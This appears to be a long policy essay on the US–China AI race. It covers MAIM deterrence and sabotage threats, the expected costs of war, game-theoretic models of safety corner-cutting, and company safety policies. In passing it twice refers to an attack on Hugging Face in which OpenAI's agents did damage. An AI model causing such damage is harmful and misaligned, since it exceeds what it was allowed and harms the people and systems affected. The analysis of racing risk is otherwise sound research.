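Under MAIM, any country that made a bid for sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with covert disruption and, if that failed, threaten physical attacks on its infrastructure. Knowing this, no country would make the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers are already close to this position, because none could safely ignore a rival that might come to dominate them or lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. Hendrycks,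 Schmidt and Wang combine MAIM with measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and with continued competition in chips and military technology.

The strategy does not depend on trust, and it gives a country that is behind a way to protect itself without racing. It could also give countries time to reach an agreement. Boudreaux and colleagues, in another study that Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

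But unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM requires a country to threaten a first strike against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay on the strategy, questions whether such a threat is credible and proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead.

Suppose that domination by a rival would be a loss of 50 to a country, and that sabotage has a 60% chance of preventing it. The expected benefit of sabotage is then 30, before counting the risk of escalation. If a war would mean a loss of 300, sabotage is worthwhile only when the chance of causing one is below 10%, or below 3% if the loss would be 1,000. A government would therefore carry out a threat to sabotage a nuclear power only if it was confident of avoiding a large war, and its rival would know this.

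Mueller's analysis points to a problem with covert sabotage too. Retaliation is a weak deterrent when the attacker is hard to identify, so a country that expects to stay hidden may use sabotage far more freely than MAIM is meant to allow, even against ordinary commercial AI. Threatening to respond in kind may not stop a country that is well behind, because it may be glad to lose its own AI project if the leader loses its project too.

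Both sides would also need to know what triggers an attack. There is no agreed point at which an ordinary training project becomes a bid for superintelligence, whereas a missile test is easy to recognise. A government would commit an act of war over a commercial product if it attacked too early, and might fail to stop the project if it waited too long. The leader could also leave its rival less time to act by hiding its progress or using methods that need less computing power.

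MAIM works only if rivals believe superintelligence is coming. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines whether China would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its power. It predicts that China will follow American progress closely, helped by capable spies and weak security at American companies. But it notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If they never change their minds, China will not threaten sabotage and MAIM will not restrain the United States. A sudden change of mind, however, could start a crisis with no warning.

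In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making AI projects harder to cripple, inspired by developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike remove much of the reason to launch one. Similarly, rivals would have less to gain from attacking an AI industry that could withstand an attack, and its own government would have less reason to panic. Frelinger and Mueller present this as an alternative to an all-out race, which they consider a serious danger to American security.

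MAIM and Rideout conflict because MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable, while Rideout is meant to protect them. Jervis's distinction helps to choose between them. If China would attack whenever it saw an easy target, resilience is the better protection. If China is mainly afraid, it may take a fortified American AI industry as a sign that Washington is preparing to win and to stop anyone from interfering. Rideout would therefore be safer if the United States also showed that it was not sprinting for superintelligence.

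### What a war would cost

Even a conventional war between the United States and China would be very expensive and deadly. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or roughly 10% of the world's yearly output, partly because factories everywhere would run short of chips. In 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, published the results of a war game that it had played 24 times and that excluded nuclear weapons. In most versions, the Chinese invasion failed, and roughly 3,200 American and 10,000 Chinese troops died in about three weeks.

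Most of the danger to human life comes from nuclear war. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 how many people would starve if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight and ruined harvests. In their smallest scenario, a war between India and Pakistan with 100 fairly small weapons, about 250 million people would lack food after two years. With larger weapons, a war between the same two countries could kill more than 2 billion people, and a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion.

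China has at least 600 nuclear weapons, but far fewer than Russia, so a war between China and the United States could fall almost anywhere in that range. The estimates may be too high. They assume that countries stop trading food. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory also modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found that much less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere.

Suppose, for illustration, that racing raises the chance of a war between the United States and China over the next decade from 5% to 7%. If such a war would cost $10 trillion, the increase adds $200 billion in expected economic costs. Expected deaths depend mostly on the chance that the war becomes nuclear.

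| Deaths if the war becomes nuclear | Added expected deaths if 1% of wars do | Added expected deaths if 10% of wars do |
|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 billion | 400,000 | 4 million |
| 5 billion | 1 million | 10 million |

Even the smallest of these figures is several times the number of military deaths in the war game. A small change in the probability of nuclear war can therefore matter more than a large change in the probability of a limited war. A policy that made a war less likely to escalate could save as many expected lives as a policy that made war less likely to start.

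Published estimates of the added probability are little more than guesses. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* put the chance of nuclear war over 30 years about 30% higher than it would be without the pathways it describes. If the chance would otherwise be 10%, it rises to 13%, which adds 7.5 million expected deaths if a war would kill 250 million people. The guess comes from a sketch for future research and concerns AI built for particular tasks, so it is little help in judging the effect of superintelligence or how much of the danger comes from racing.

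Racing could also make war less likely. If a stronger American military deterred an invasion of Taiwan and so cut the chance of war from 5% to 4%, it would save 2 million expected lives, assuming one war in ten would become nuclear and kill 2 billion people. Burdette and Demelash's finding suggests that the risk of war may stay low while neither side has AGI and rise when one side has it and can see the other catching up.

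## How rivalry lowers safety: models of corner-cutting

A race can end in catastrophe without a war. Testing an AI system takes time, so a developer that skips tests may finish ahead of a more careful rival. Several mathematical models of this choice help explain when rivals cut corners, though none can predict how likely a disaster is. Much depends on how badly each side thinks it would fare if the other won.

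### Dread of the other side's victory

Most later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, there is an 80% chance that its AI works as intended and a 20% chance that it causes a disaster for everyone.

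A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the team's enmity, which is how bad it considers a rival's safe victory as a fraction of how bad a disaster would be. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − 0.2. The follower's AI would then work with probability of about *s* − 0.2, so overtaking is worth about that much to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The follower therefore overtakes whenever *e* × *s* exceeds 0.2, and the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its safety at or below 0.2 ÷ *e*.

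| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in this calculation only the follower's enmity limits the leader's caution. If the United States is ahead, its caution is limited by how much China dreads an American victory. American talk of global dominance could increase that dread and so make American developers less cautious, even if nobody in Washington became more afraid of China.

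A smaller lead also makes the race more dangerous. If the teams are exactly level, any enmity above 0 leads both to take no precautions. It is hard to believe that real governments would behave this way, and the result follows from the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins.

### When knowing more increases the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's. They assumed each team's capability was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A high *μ* means capability matters more than cutting corners.

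The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *μ* = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *μ* = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *μ* = 2, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The percentages are chances of disaster. Disaster is always least likely when teams know nothing about their positions in the race. A team in that situation expects an even chance of winning, so it has a lot to lose by making its own AI dangerous. If it finds out that it is weak, it has less to lose and takes more risks.

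Knowing the rival's capability can also be dangerous, depending on the circumstances. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams cut corners on safety, but they usually lose to stronger, more careful ones, so the worst outcomes occur only when both teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners whenever the follower is close behind, even if both are strong. If skill matters a great deal, two closely matched teams are more common than two weak ones, so public information is more dangerous than private information.

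In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to complete ignorance, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. That description is less realistic now that companies can watch their models improve from one version to the next. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledged that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

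Adding teams increases the danger in most versions of the model. When *μ* and enmity are both 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour mergers and joint projects, which would also reduce enmity.

### Close races and luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. They measure how decisive a race is with a number *m*. A state's chance of winning is

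1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × its lead)),

where exp is the exponential function and the lead is the difference between the two scores. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, a 73% chance if *m* is 10, and a 99% chance if *m* is 50. In the first case, cutting corners gains it very little. In the last, a small cut in safety can decide the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also found that public information can affect safety in either direction, because two states may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and abandon safety. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

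Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, it had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4. Better information might have prevented much of that race. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned that it was narrowly behind in space and sped up its own satellite programme. These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they are weak evidence for the model because they were chosen as illustrations and mostly show states going faster rather than taking less care.

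The AI race between the United States and China may resemble the space race more than the missile race. Companies release their models and publish test results, so each side can see roughly how close the other is. The American calls to race harder after DeepSeek nearly caught up fit this comparison. They also cast doubt on Sarah Kreps's hope that better estimates of each other's progress will calm the two countries. The countries may need to share information to check an agreement, but without one, publishing who is ahead could make a close race worse.

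In another version of the model, the loser's safety matters too, since a state can cause a disaster with an early test even if it never wins. Each state then takes less care, because its caution also benefits a rival it does not want to win. With an enmity of 0.9 and both states contributing equally to the risk, states that do not know their own capabilities choose a level of safety 45% lower than if only the winner's safety counted. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that this version is more realistic, since OpenAI's agents did damage long before anyone had won the race.

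Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which dictatorships mind disasters less than democracies do. The dictatorship cuts its safety, and the democracy racing against it then cuts its own. Advocates of racing often say that China would be reckless with superintelligence. If they are right, that is a reason to want the United States to win, but also to expect it to be less careful than it would be against another democracy. The assumption that dictatorships mind disasters less is uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues base it on evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war, which may not carry over to AI. Victor Shih's account of a party afraid of its own AI suggests the opposite.

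*Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, a moderately hostile follower waits to deploy until it has caught up with the leader, but a very hostile one that is close behind may deploy earlier to try to get ahead.

### When an agreement can hold

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) replaces the sliding scale of safety with a choice between two speeds. Each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates and takes less care. The first to reach AGI gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both lose *c* if either has accelerated.

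Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20, and a country that keeps to the normal pace has a 30% chance of beating one that accelerates. If both keep to the normal pace, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 60. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning to 70%, which adds 0.2 × 80 = 16 to its expected payoff before subtracting *c*. If *c* is 10, the country benefits from accelerating, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 20, it does not benefit as long as the other country holds back, so they are in a trust dilemma.

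In this model, no danger is great enough to make a country hold back when its rival is accelerating, because the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Holding back would only reduce the country's chance of winning. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result would change if a second country's acceleration added to the danger, as it probably would.

The other version of the game has many rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. Suppose *c* is 10, so a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. The countries agree to keep the normal pace, and if either cheats, both accelerate from the next round on. Suppose also that they earn the same from ordinary AI in the meantime whatever they do. A country that cheats expects 60 + 16 − 10 = 66 if AGI arrives in that round. If AGI does not arrive, it expects 50, because its rival then accelerates too. Keeping the agreement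 is worth 60, so a country gains by cheating only if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is above 62.5%.

An agreement might therefore hold for years and then collapse when both countries think AGI is about to arrive. It also depends on each country noticing within one round that the other has cheated. The agreement is harder to keep if faster development raises the countries' earnings in the meantime by bringing in more customers, as it often does now. An accident that turned the public against a reckless developer would make it easier to keep.

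*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extended this kind of analysis to risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. These risks might give rivals a shared reason to limit who has the technology.

### How costly a catastrophe must be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. It responds to critics who think states face a prisoner's dilemma.

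In their model, a state scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if there is a catastrophe. *W* is the winner's advantage: how much a state loses when its rival wins safely, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). *C* is the cost of catastrophe, measured against the value of a safe win. If *s* is the state's own safety and *r* is its rival's, its expected payoff is

chance of winning × [*s* − (1 − *s*) × *C*] + chance of losing × [*r* × (1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*) × *C*].

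A state that pauses has a safety of 1, while one that races has a safety of 0.85, which means a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Racing also improves a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on a measure of uncertainty, *σ*. If *σ* is 0.1, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses has about an 82% chance of winning.

The table shows one state's payoffs when the two states are equally capable, *σ* is 0.1 and *W* is 1. These figures and the thresholds below are calculated from the formulas in the paper's appendix.

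| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.5 | 0.1824 − 0.1226*C* |
| **Race** | 0.6949 − 0.1226*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better when 0.5 > 0.6949 − 0.1226*C*, or when *C* is above about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing is better only when *C* is above about 8.9. Both thresholds are lower when less depends on winning.

| | *W* = 1 | *W* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
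| Mutual pausing is stable if *C* is at least | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Pausing is better even if the rival races if *C* is at least | 8.9 | 5.9 |

The thresholds for pausing are much higher when the rival is racing, because pausing alone achieves little. If both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses, the other will probably still win, so the chance falls only to about 12%. If both pause, it falls to 0.

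Roussel and colleagues describe four possible situations, which they call worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the follower races because this is its best chance to catch up.

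The table shows what the formulas predict when *W* is 1, for level rivals and for a pair in which one leads by 0.2.

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Level rivals | One side leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

If only the follower races, it raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% and creates an almost 6% risk of catastrophe. The leader still prefers to pause, because it remains the favourite and joining the race would make a catastrophe more likely. This is some comfort to people who fear that an American pause would hand victory to China, but only if the American lead is large.

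The thresholds depend heavily on the assumed 15% risk. If racing carries a 5% risk, mutual pausing between level rivals with *W* at 1 is stable only when *C* is at least 2.9. At a 30% risk, *C* only has to be at least 0.6. Roussel and colleagues based the 15% figure on surveys in which 38–51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those surveys concern AI in general and don't show how much safer it would be to pause.

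*σ* measures how much luck decides the race. They describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their equations one of the two states always builds it. A *σ* of 0.1 is the same as an *m* of 10 in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Doubling *σ* halves the threshold for mutual pausing from 1.6 to 0.8, because racing then does less to improve a state's chances.

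If both states pause under the model's "moratorium", one of them still builds superintelligence safely and gets the full advantage of winning, whereas neither would win under a real ban. If each state valued the balance under a ban at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the threshold would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8. If each valued it at only 0.4, because it would go without the benefits of superintelligence, the threshold would rise to about 2.4.

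Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite expert warnings, the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023, and polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But most of this evidence comes from the West, and a government can sign a declaration without changing its plans. The White House called for global dominance in 2025 despite public concern.

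### A belief that helps to cause the danger

The models by Armstrong and Roussel use different scales, but converting between them is easy. In Roussel's model, losing safely leaves a state *W* worse off than winning, and catastrophe leaves it 1 + *C* worse off, so enmity in Armstrong's model is *W* ÷ (1 + *C*). For level rivals with a 15% risk and a *σ* of 0.1, mutual pausing is stable when enmity is at most 0.39, and pausing against a racing rival is worthwhile when it is at most 0.10. A government should therefore accept a mutual pause if it thinks a rival's victory would be less than about 39% as bad as a catastrophe.

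Believing that the welfare difference is large gives a government a reason to want to win, but it also makes the race more dangerous. Suppose two level rivals both put *C* at 1 and *W* at 0.6, so each has an enmity of 0.3. A mutual pause is stable and carries no risk of catastrophe. Now suppose one government becomes convinced it would lose everything if the other won. Its *W* rises to 1 and its enmity to 0.5, so it races. The other then does better by racing too, although its beliefs have not changed, and the risk of catastrophe rises to 15%.

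Even by its own standards, the more frightened government expects only 0.275 from a race, compared with 0.5 from a mutual pause. Its fear may still be justified, and a government can't ignore a real threat just because taking it seriously is dangerous. But the worse it thinks a rival's victory would be, the more it needs inspections and penalties that would make restraint safe.

*W* measures a state's own loss, which may be very different from the world's. Rulers who would lose power if their rival won might put *W* at 1 even if their people would live almost as well afterwards. If an impartial judge put *W* at 0.3 and *C* at 1, enmity would be only 0.15, and the judge would want both countries to pause, but the rulers would race. A state may also undercount *C* by ignoring foreigners and future generations. *W* can instead understate the world's loss, since a country protected by its own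 nuclear weapons might lose little from a rival's victory that was terrible for people elsewhere.

Rivals could reduce enmity by agreeing to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models an agreement in which companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose a company has an enmity of 0.8, the winner must give away half its profits, and the company thinks this spending would be 20% as bad as a disaster. Its effective enmity falls to 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.44. The team that leads by 0.2 in the earlier example could then raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.45.

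Bova and colleagues found that companies gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. But a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise, which is also a weakness of Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China.

### What AI companies have done

Some companies have written the logic of these models into their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 said the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 said OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

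Anthropic's reasoning resembles the calculation in which one state's pause cuts the risk only from 15% to 12%. The reasoning may be correct for each company separately, but if they all follow it, the least careful company can lower everyone's standards. These clauses are evidence of how companies think about competitors, but they do not show that any company has cut its safeguards for this reason.

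The companies' response to Amodei's pacing proposal in September 2026 also fits the models. The only step that Anthropic took alone, admitting outside evaluators, slows it only slightly, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Rivals in a trust dilemma would be expected to begin with small steps that the other can match. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma might act the same way, since it could support a general slowdown that it expected never to happen.

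Companies also compete for reasons that have little to do with hostility. A developer may release a model early to please investors, even if it thinks well of its rivals. Lower tension between the United States and China would not remove that pressure. In the models by Roussel and by Abraham, each country is a single player, but an American government that wanted to pause would have to restrain several companies, and it might care more about its next election than about a distant risk.

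Safety can also help a developer compete, because customers want reliable systems and a company that can control its AI may be able to use it for more valuable work. The corner-cutting models include only precautions that slow development, so they probably exaggerate how much competition harms ordinary reliability. They are a better guide to precautions against rare disasters, because customers may never notice those precautions.

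Roussel's model allows only one decision, but governments and companies can change course as they learn. An early accident that does little damage, like the attack on Hugging Face, could make later disasters less likely by persuading rivals that *C* is higher than they thought. It might make them more likely if each side concluded only that the other's AI was dangerous.

The model also assumes that both states agree about how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose two evenly matched rivals both put *W* at 1, but the first puts *C* at 10 and the second puts it at 1. The first pauses whatever its rival does, and the second races. The second then has an 82% chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is about 12%. If the first state put *C* at 5, it would prefer a mutual pause but would race once it realised its rival was not going to stop.

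## Weighing the welfare difference against the risks

To choose between racing and ceding, someone has to combine the chances of war and catastrophe with the value of the futures that might follow. On one simple formula, racing is worth

(1 − *wd*) × [*p* × (1 − *r_U*) × *V_U* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r_C*) × *V_C*],

and ceding is worth

(1 − *r_N*) × *V_N*.

The letters stand for:

- *w*: how much racing adds to the chance of a major war.
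- *d*: the share of the future's value that such a war would destroy.
- *p*: the chance that the United States wins the race.
- *r_U*, *r_C* and *r_N*: the chance of catastrophe, such as loss of control, if the United States wins a race, if China wins one, and if China builds superintelligence without a race.
- *V_U*, *V_C* and *V_N*: the value of the future in each of those three cases if there is no catastrophe. Catastrophe itself scores 0.

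Suppose that the risk is the same whichever country wins, and that a Chinese-led future is equally good with or without a race. Whether racing is worthwhile then depends on how likely the United States is to win, how much racing lowers the chance of avoiding war and catastrophe, and how much worse a Chinese-led future would be than a US-led one. The table shows how much worse it would have to be to justify racing.

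| Racing cuts the chance of avoiding disaster by | 50% chance of an American win | 80% chance of an American win |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% worse | 6% worse |
| 10% | 18% worse | 12% worse |
| 20% | 33% worse | 24% worse |
| 50% | 67% worse | 56% worse |

A 10% cut in the chance of avoiding disaster means a relative cut, such as from 80% to 72%. If racing adds little danger, even a small welfare difference justifies it. If racing halves the chance of avoiding disaster, it is justified only if a Chinese-led future would be worth less than half as much as an American-led one, even if the United States were very likely to win.

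### An early attempt to fill in the numbers

A 2024 Monte Carlo analysis used much the same formula without the war term. This kind of analysis draws each uncertain number at random from a range its author finds plausible, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The 2024 analysis assigned a value of 0 to extinction and 1 to a future in which an international consortium builds transformative AI without time pressure. The author guessed the other average values.

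| | United States wins a race | China wins a race | United States cedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Value without catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Racing came out at 0.754 and ceding at 0.722, to the author's surprise.

The author gave Chinese-led futures high scores partly because most of humanity's potential lies in settling space after long reflection, and nearly all governments seem likely to do that badly. The author also saw a 35% chance that the Americans in charge of the AI would ignore the public and seize power. The author assigned China a higher risk because safety plays a smaller role in its public debate, but did not raise it further because the Chinese state might act more coherently than the American one if its leaders became convinced of the danger.

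The analysis also covered a campaign for an international project. The project would have a 2% risk of catastrophe, so a successful campaign would be worth 0.98, while a failed one would leave China to build the AI alone. The campaign was worth 0.748 with a 10% chance of success, slightly less than racing, and 0.774 with a 20% chance. The averages imply that the campaign and racing break even at about a 13% chance of success.

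That threshold is high only because, in this scenario, the United States gives up the race even if the campaign fails. Supporters of a treaty usually want to keep competing until China signs. Suppose a failed campaign instead slowed the United States enough to cut its chance of winning from 53% to 50%. The campaign would then be worth trying if it had about a 3% chance of success.

### Does racing add any danger?

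The choice of inputs almost entirely removes the main argument against racing, which is that it raises the risk of catastrophe. The assumed risk is 10% if the United States wins the race and 20% if it loses. With a 53% chance of an American win, racing carries a risk of 0.53 × 10% + 0.47 × 20%, or 14.7%, compared with 15% for ceding. Racing comes out ahead in this analysis because it gives the United States a chance to lead at no extra risk.

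One reader objected that the author had assumed the conclusion by treating safety as depending mostly on how hard the problem is, rather than on how much effort people put into it. The author replied that effort did matter in the model, since China's risk fell from 20% to 15% without a race and the consortium's was only 2%. But if enough time and care can bring the risk down to 2%, it is odd that a Chinese project with no American rival would still run a higher risk than an American project in a race. If the risk from ceding were below about 11% instead of 15%, ceding would be the better option.

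The analysis used figures meant to suit a typical reader, but the author was also much more pessimistic than those figures, putting the chance of doom at about 60%, mostly from races, and at about 45% without a race. With those risks in the formula and everything else unchanged, racing is worth about 0.35 and ceding about 0.47.

People who fear a Chinese victory often worry more about the value of the future than about the risk of catastrophe. In *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, an online exchange about extinction risk, one participant reported that the usual worry was a less valuable far future under Chinese control. The questioner doubted that the United States would shut down a profitable but dangerous project sooner than China would. The 2024 result doesn't depend on which country would act sooner. If the risk were 15% whichever country won, racing would still be worth 0.748.

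### How easily the answer changes

The next table uses the formula to recalculate the 2024 result with different inputs, assuming a 53% chance of an American win.

| Change to the inputs | Racing | Ceding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.754 | 0.722 |
| Racing adds a 5% expected loss from war | 0.716 | 0.722 |
| All three futures are worth 0.95 | 0.810 | 0.808 |
| Chinese-led futures are worth 0.45 after a race and 0.50 without one | 0.622 | 0.425 |
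| Risks of catastrophe are 40%, 50% and 30% | 0.490 | 0.595 |
| Both of the last two changes | 0.408 | 0.350 |

An expected loss from war of about 4% is enough to reverse the original result, but that is a large loss. In the earlier example, where racing made war 2 percentage points more likely, even the highest figure was 10 million expected deaths, or about 0.1% of the world's population. For the loss to reach 4%, racing would have to make war at least 4 percentage points more likely even if the war destroyed nearly everything of value, and more likely still if the war were less destructive. On these figures, war is therefore a decisive objection only if racing raises the risk of war far more than most of its critics have shown. The risk of war matters more when racing and ceding are otherwise closer in value.

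The value of a Chinese-led future has a much larger effect, and people disagree widely about it. *China won't win the AI race* describes the Chinese state as only "mildly more authoritarian" than the American one, while Freedom House puts them 75 points apart on a 100-point scale. Someone who agreed with the essay might choose the row where all futures are equally good, and racing and ceding are practically tied. Someone who trusted Freedom House and expected the gap to last might choose the row where racing wins by almost 0.2.

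In the last row, racing comes out ahead even though it raises the risk of catastrophe from 30% to about 45%, because the reader has valued the alternative future at only half as much as the best one. This is a milder form of "better dead than red", and a critic could accept every number in the row and still think the gamble wrong.

### What the formula leaves out

The 2024 analysis put China about a year behind the United States but drew the two arrival dates independently from ranges that spanned decades. A draw could pair a Chinese success in 2031 with an American one in 2045, as if the technology were easy in one country and hard in the other. As a result, the United States won only about 53% of the time. If China's date were the American date plus one year, give or take about a year, the United States would win about 84% of the time and racing would be worth 0.82. The author later linked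 the two dates and reported almost no change in the results, which would be surprising unless the race was still nearly even in the new version.

There are good reasons to think the United States is ahead in the race. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028, mainly because it has fewer advanced chips. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's total computing power at ten times China's. A higher chance of winning makes racing look better, but it also gives the United States room to be careful.

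Suppose American developers could cut their own risk from 10% to 5% by moving more slowly. On the 2024 figures, this would be worth doing even if it lowered the American chance of winning from 53% to 44%. The analysis did not include this option. It also assumed that China would certainly come first if the United States stopped racing. But the United States might still win if it only slowed down, and China might slow down too. If the United States kept a 37% chance of leading without a race, and the risk of catastrophe stayed at 15%, racing and not racing would be equally good.

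The analysis also drew risks and values separately, although they may be correlated. A government that takes care to control its AI may also treat people better. Suppose there are two equally likely Chinese governments. The careful one has a 10% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 1.0 after a race, while the careless one has a 30% risk and a future worth 0.6. The average risk is still 20% and the average value is still 0.8, so multiplying the 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.8 gives 0.64. But the true average is 0.66, because the careless government's worse future is also the one more likely to end in catastrophe. A similar correction of 0.02 for ceding would reduce racing's lead by about a third, since ceding always leads to a Chinese government and racing does only about half the time.

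Several readers made the more basic complaint that the analysis ignored how each country responds to the other. The author agreed but did not know how to include these responses.

### Later estimates

More recent work has modelled the risks of a race better than it has valued the possible futures. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country six months ahead of its follower. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both pause. The leader can pause alone without being overtaken because the follower initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's advances, and it loses this source of progress as the gap closes. Safety research continues during the pause, so the leader is better prepared when it reaches the most dangerous stage.

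On these figures, racing would be hard to justify. Suppose racing guaranteed an American victory and pausing guaranteed a Chinese one. This assumption is far more favourable to racing than anything in the model. Racing would then be worth 0.20 × *V_U* and pausing 0.71 × *V_C*, so racing would be better only if a Chinese-led future were worth less than 28% of an American-led one.

But Gan presents the scenario behind these figures as an illustration. Its starting point, a 75% chance of catastrophe for a single unrestrained developer, comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. The results also assume that all danger ends as soon as one country finishes, perhaps because the winner can then defend everyone. Under that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7%. If the follower instead continues until it has built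 its own system, the chance is 79%. The benefit of pausing therefore depends heavily on what the winner does about everyone else's AI.

The risk also depends on when a pause begins. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a 12-month pause at the start of rapid AI progress lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, even if researchers learn nothing about safety while they wait. This is because the early systems are not very dangerous, and developers who resume with more computing power pass through the later, riskier stages more quickly. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because people then spend a year living with a more dangerous system. The early benefit would shrink or disappear if moving twice as fast were more than twice as dangerous. No single value of *r* can represent all of these choices.

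Gan also has to assign numbers to the two countries' preferences. In the main example, a country values survival at 1 and sole control of the future at another 4. If its rival is advancing, it gets 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting, so it races. If control were worth only 2, racing would bring 0.4 and waiting would still bring 0.6, so it would wait. Racing becomes the better choice when control is worth more than about 2.7, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the value assigned to either survival or control.

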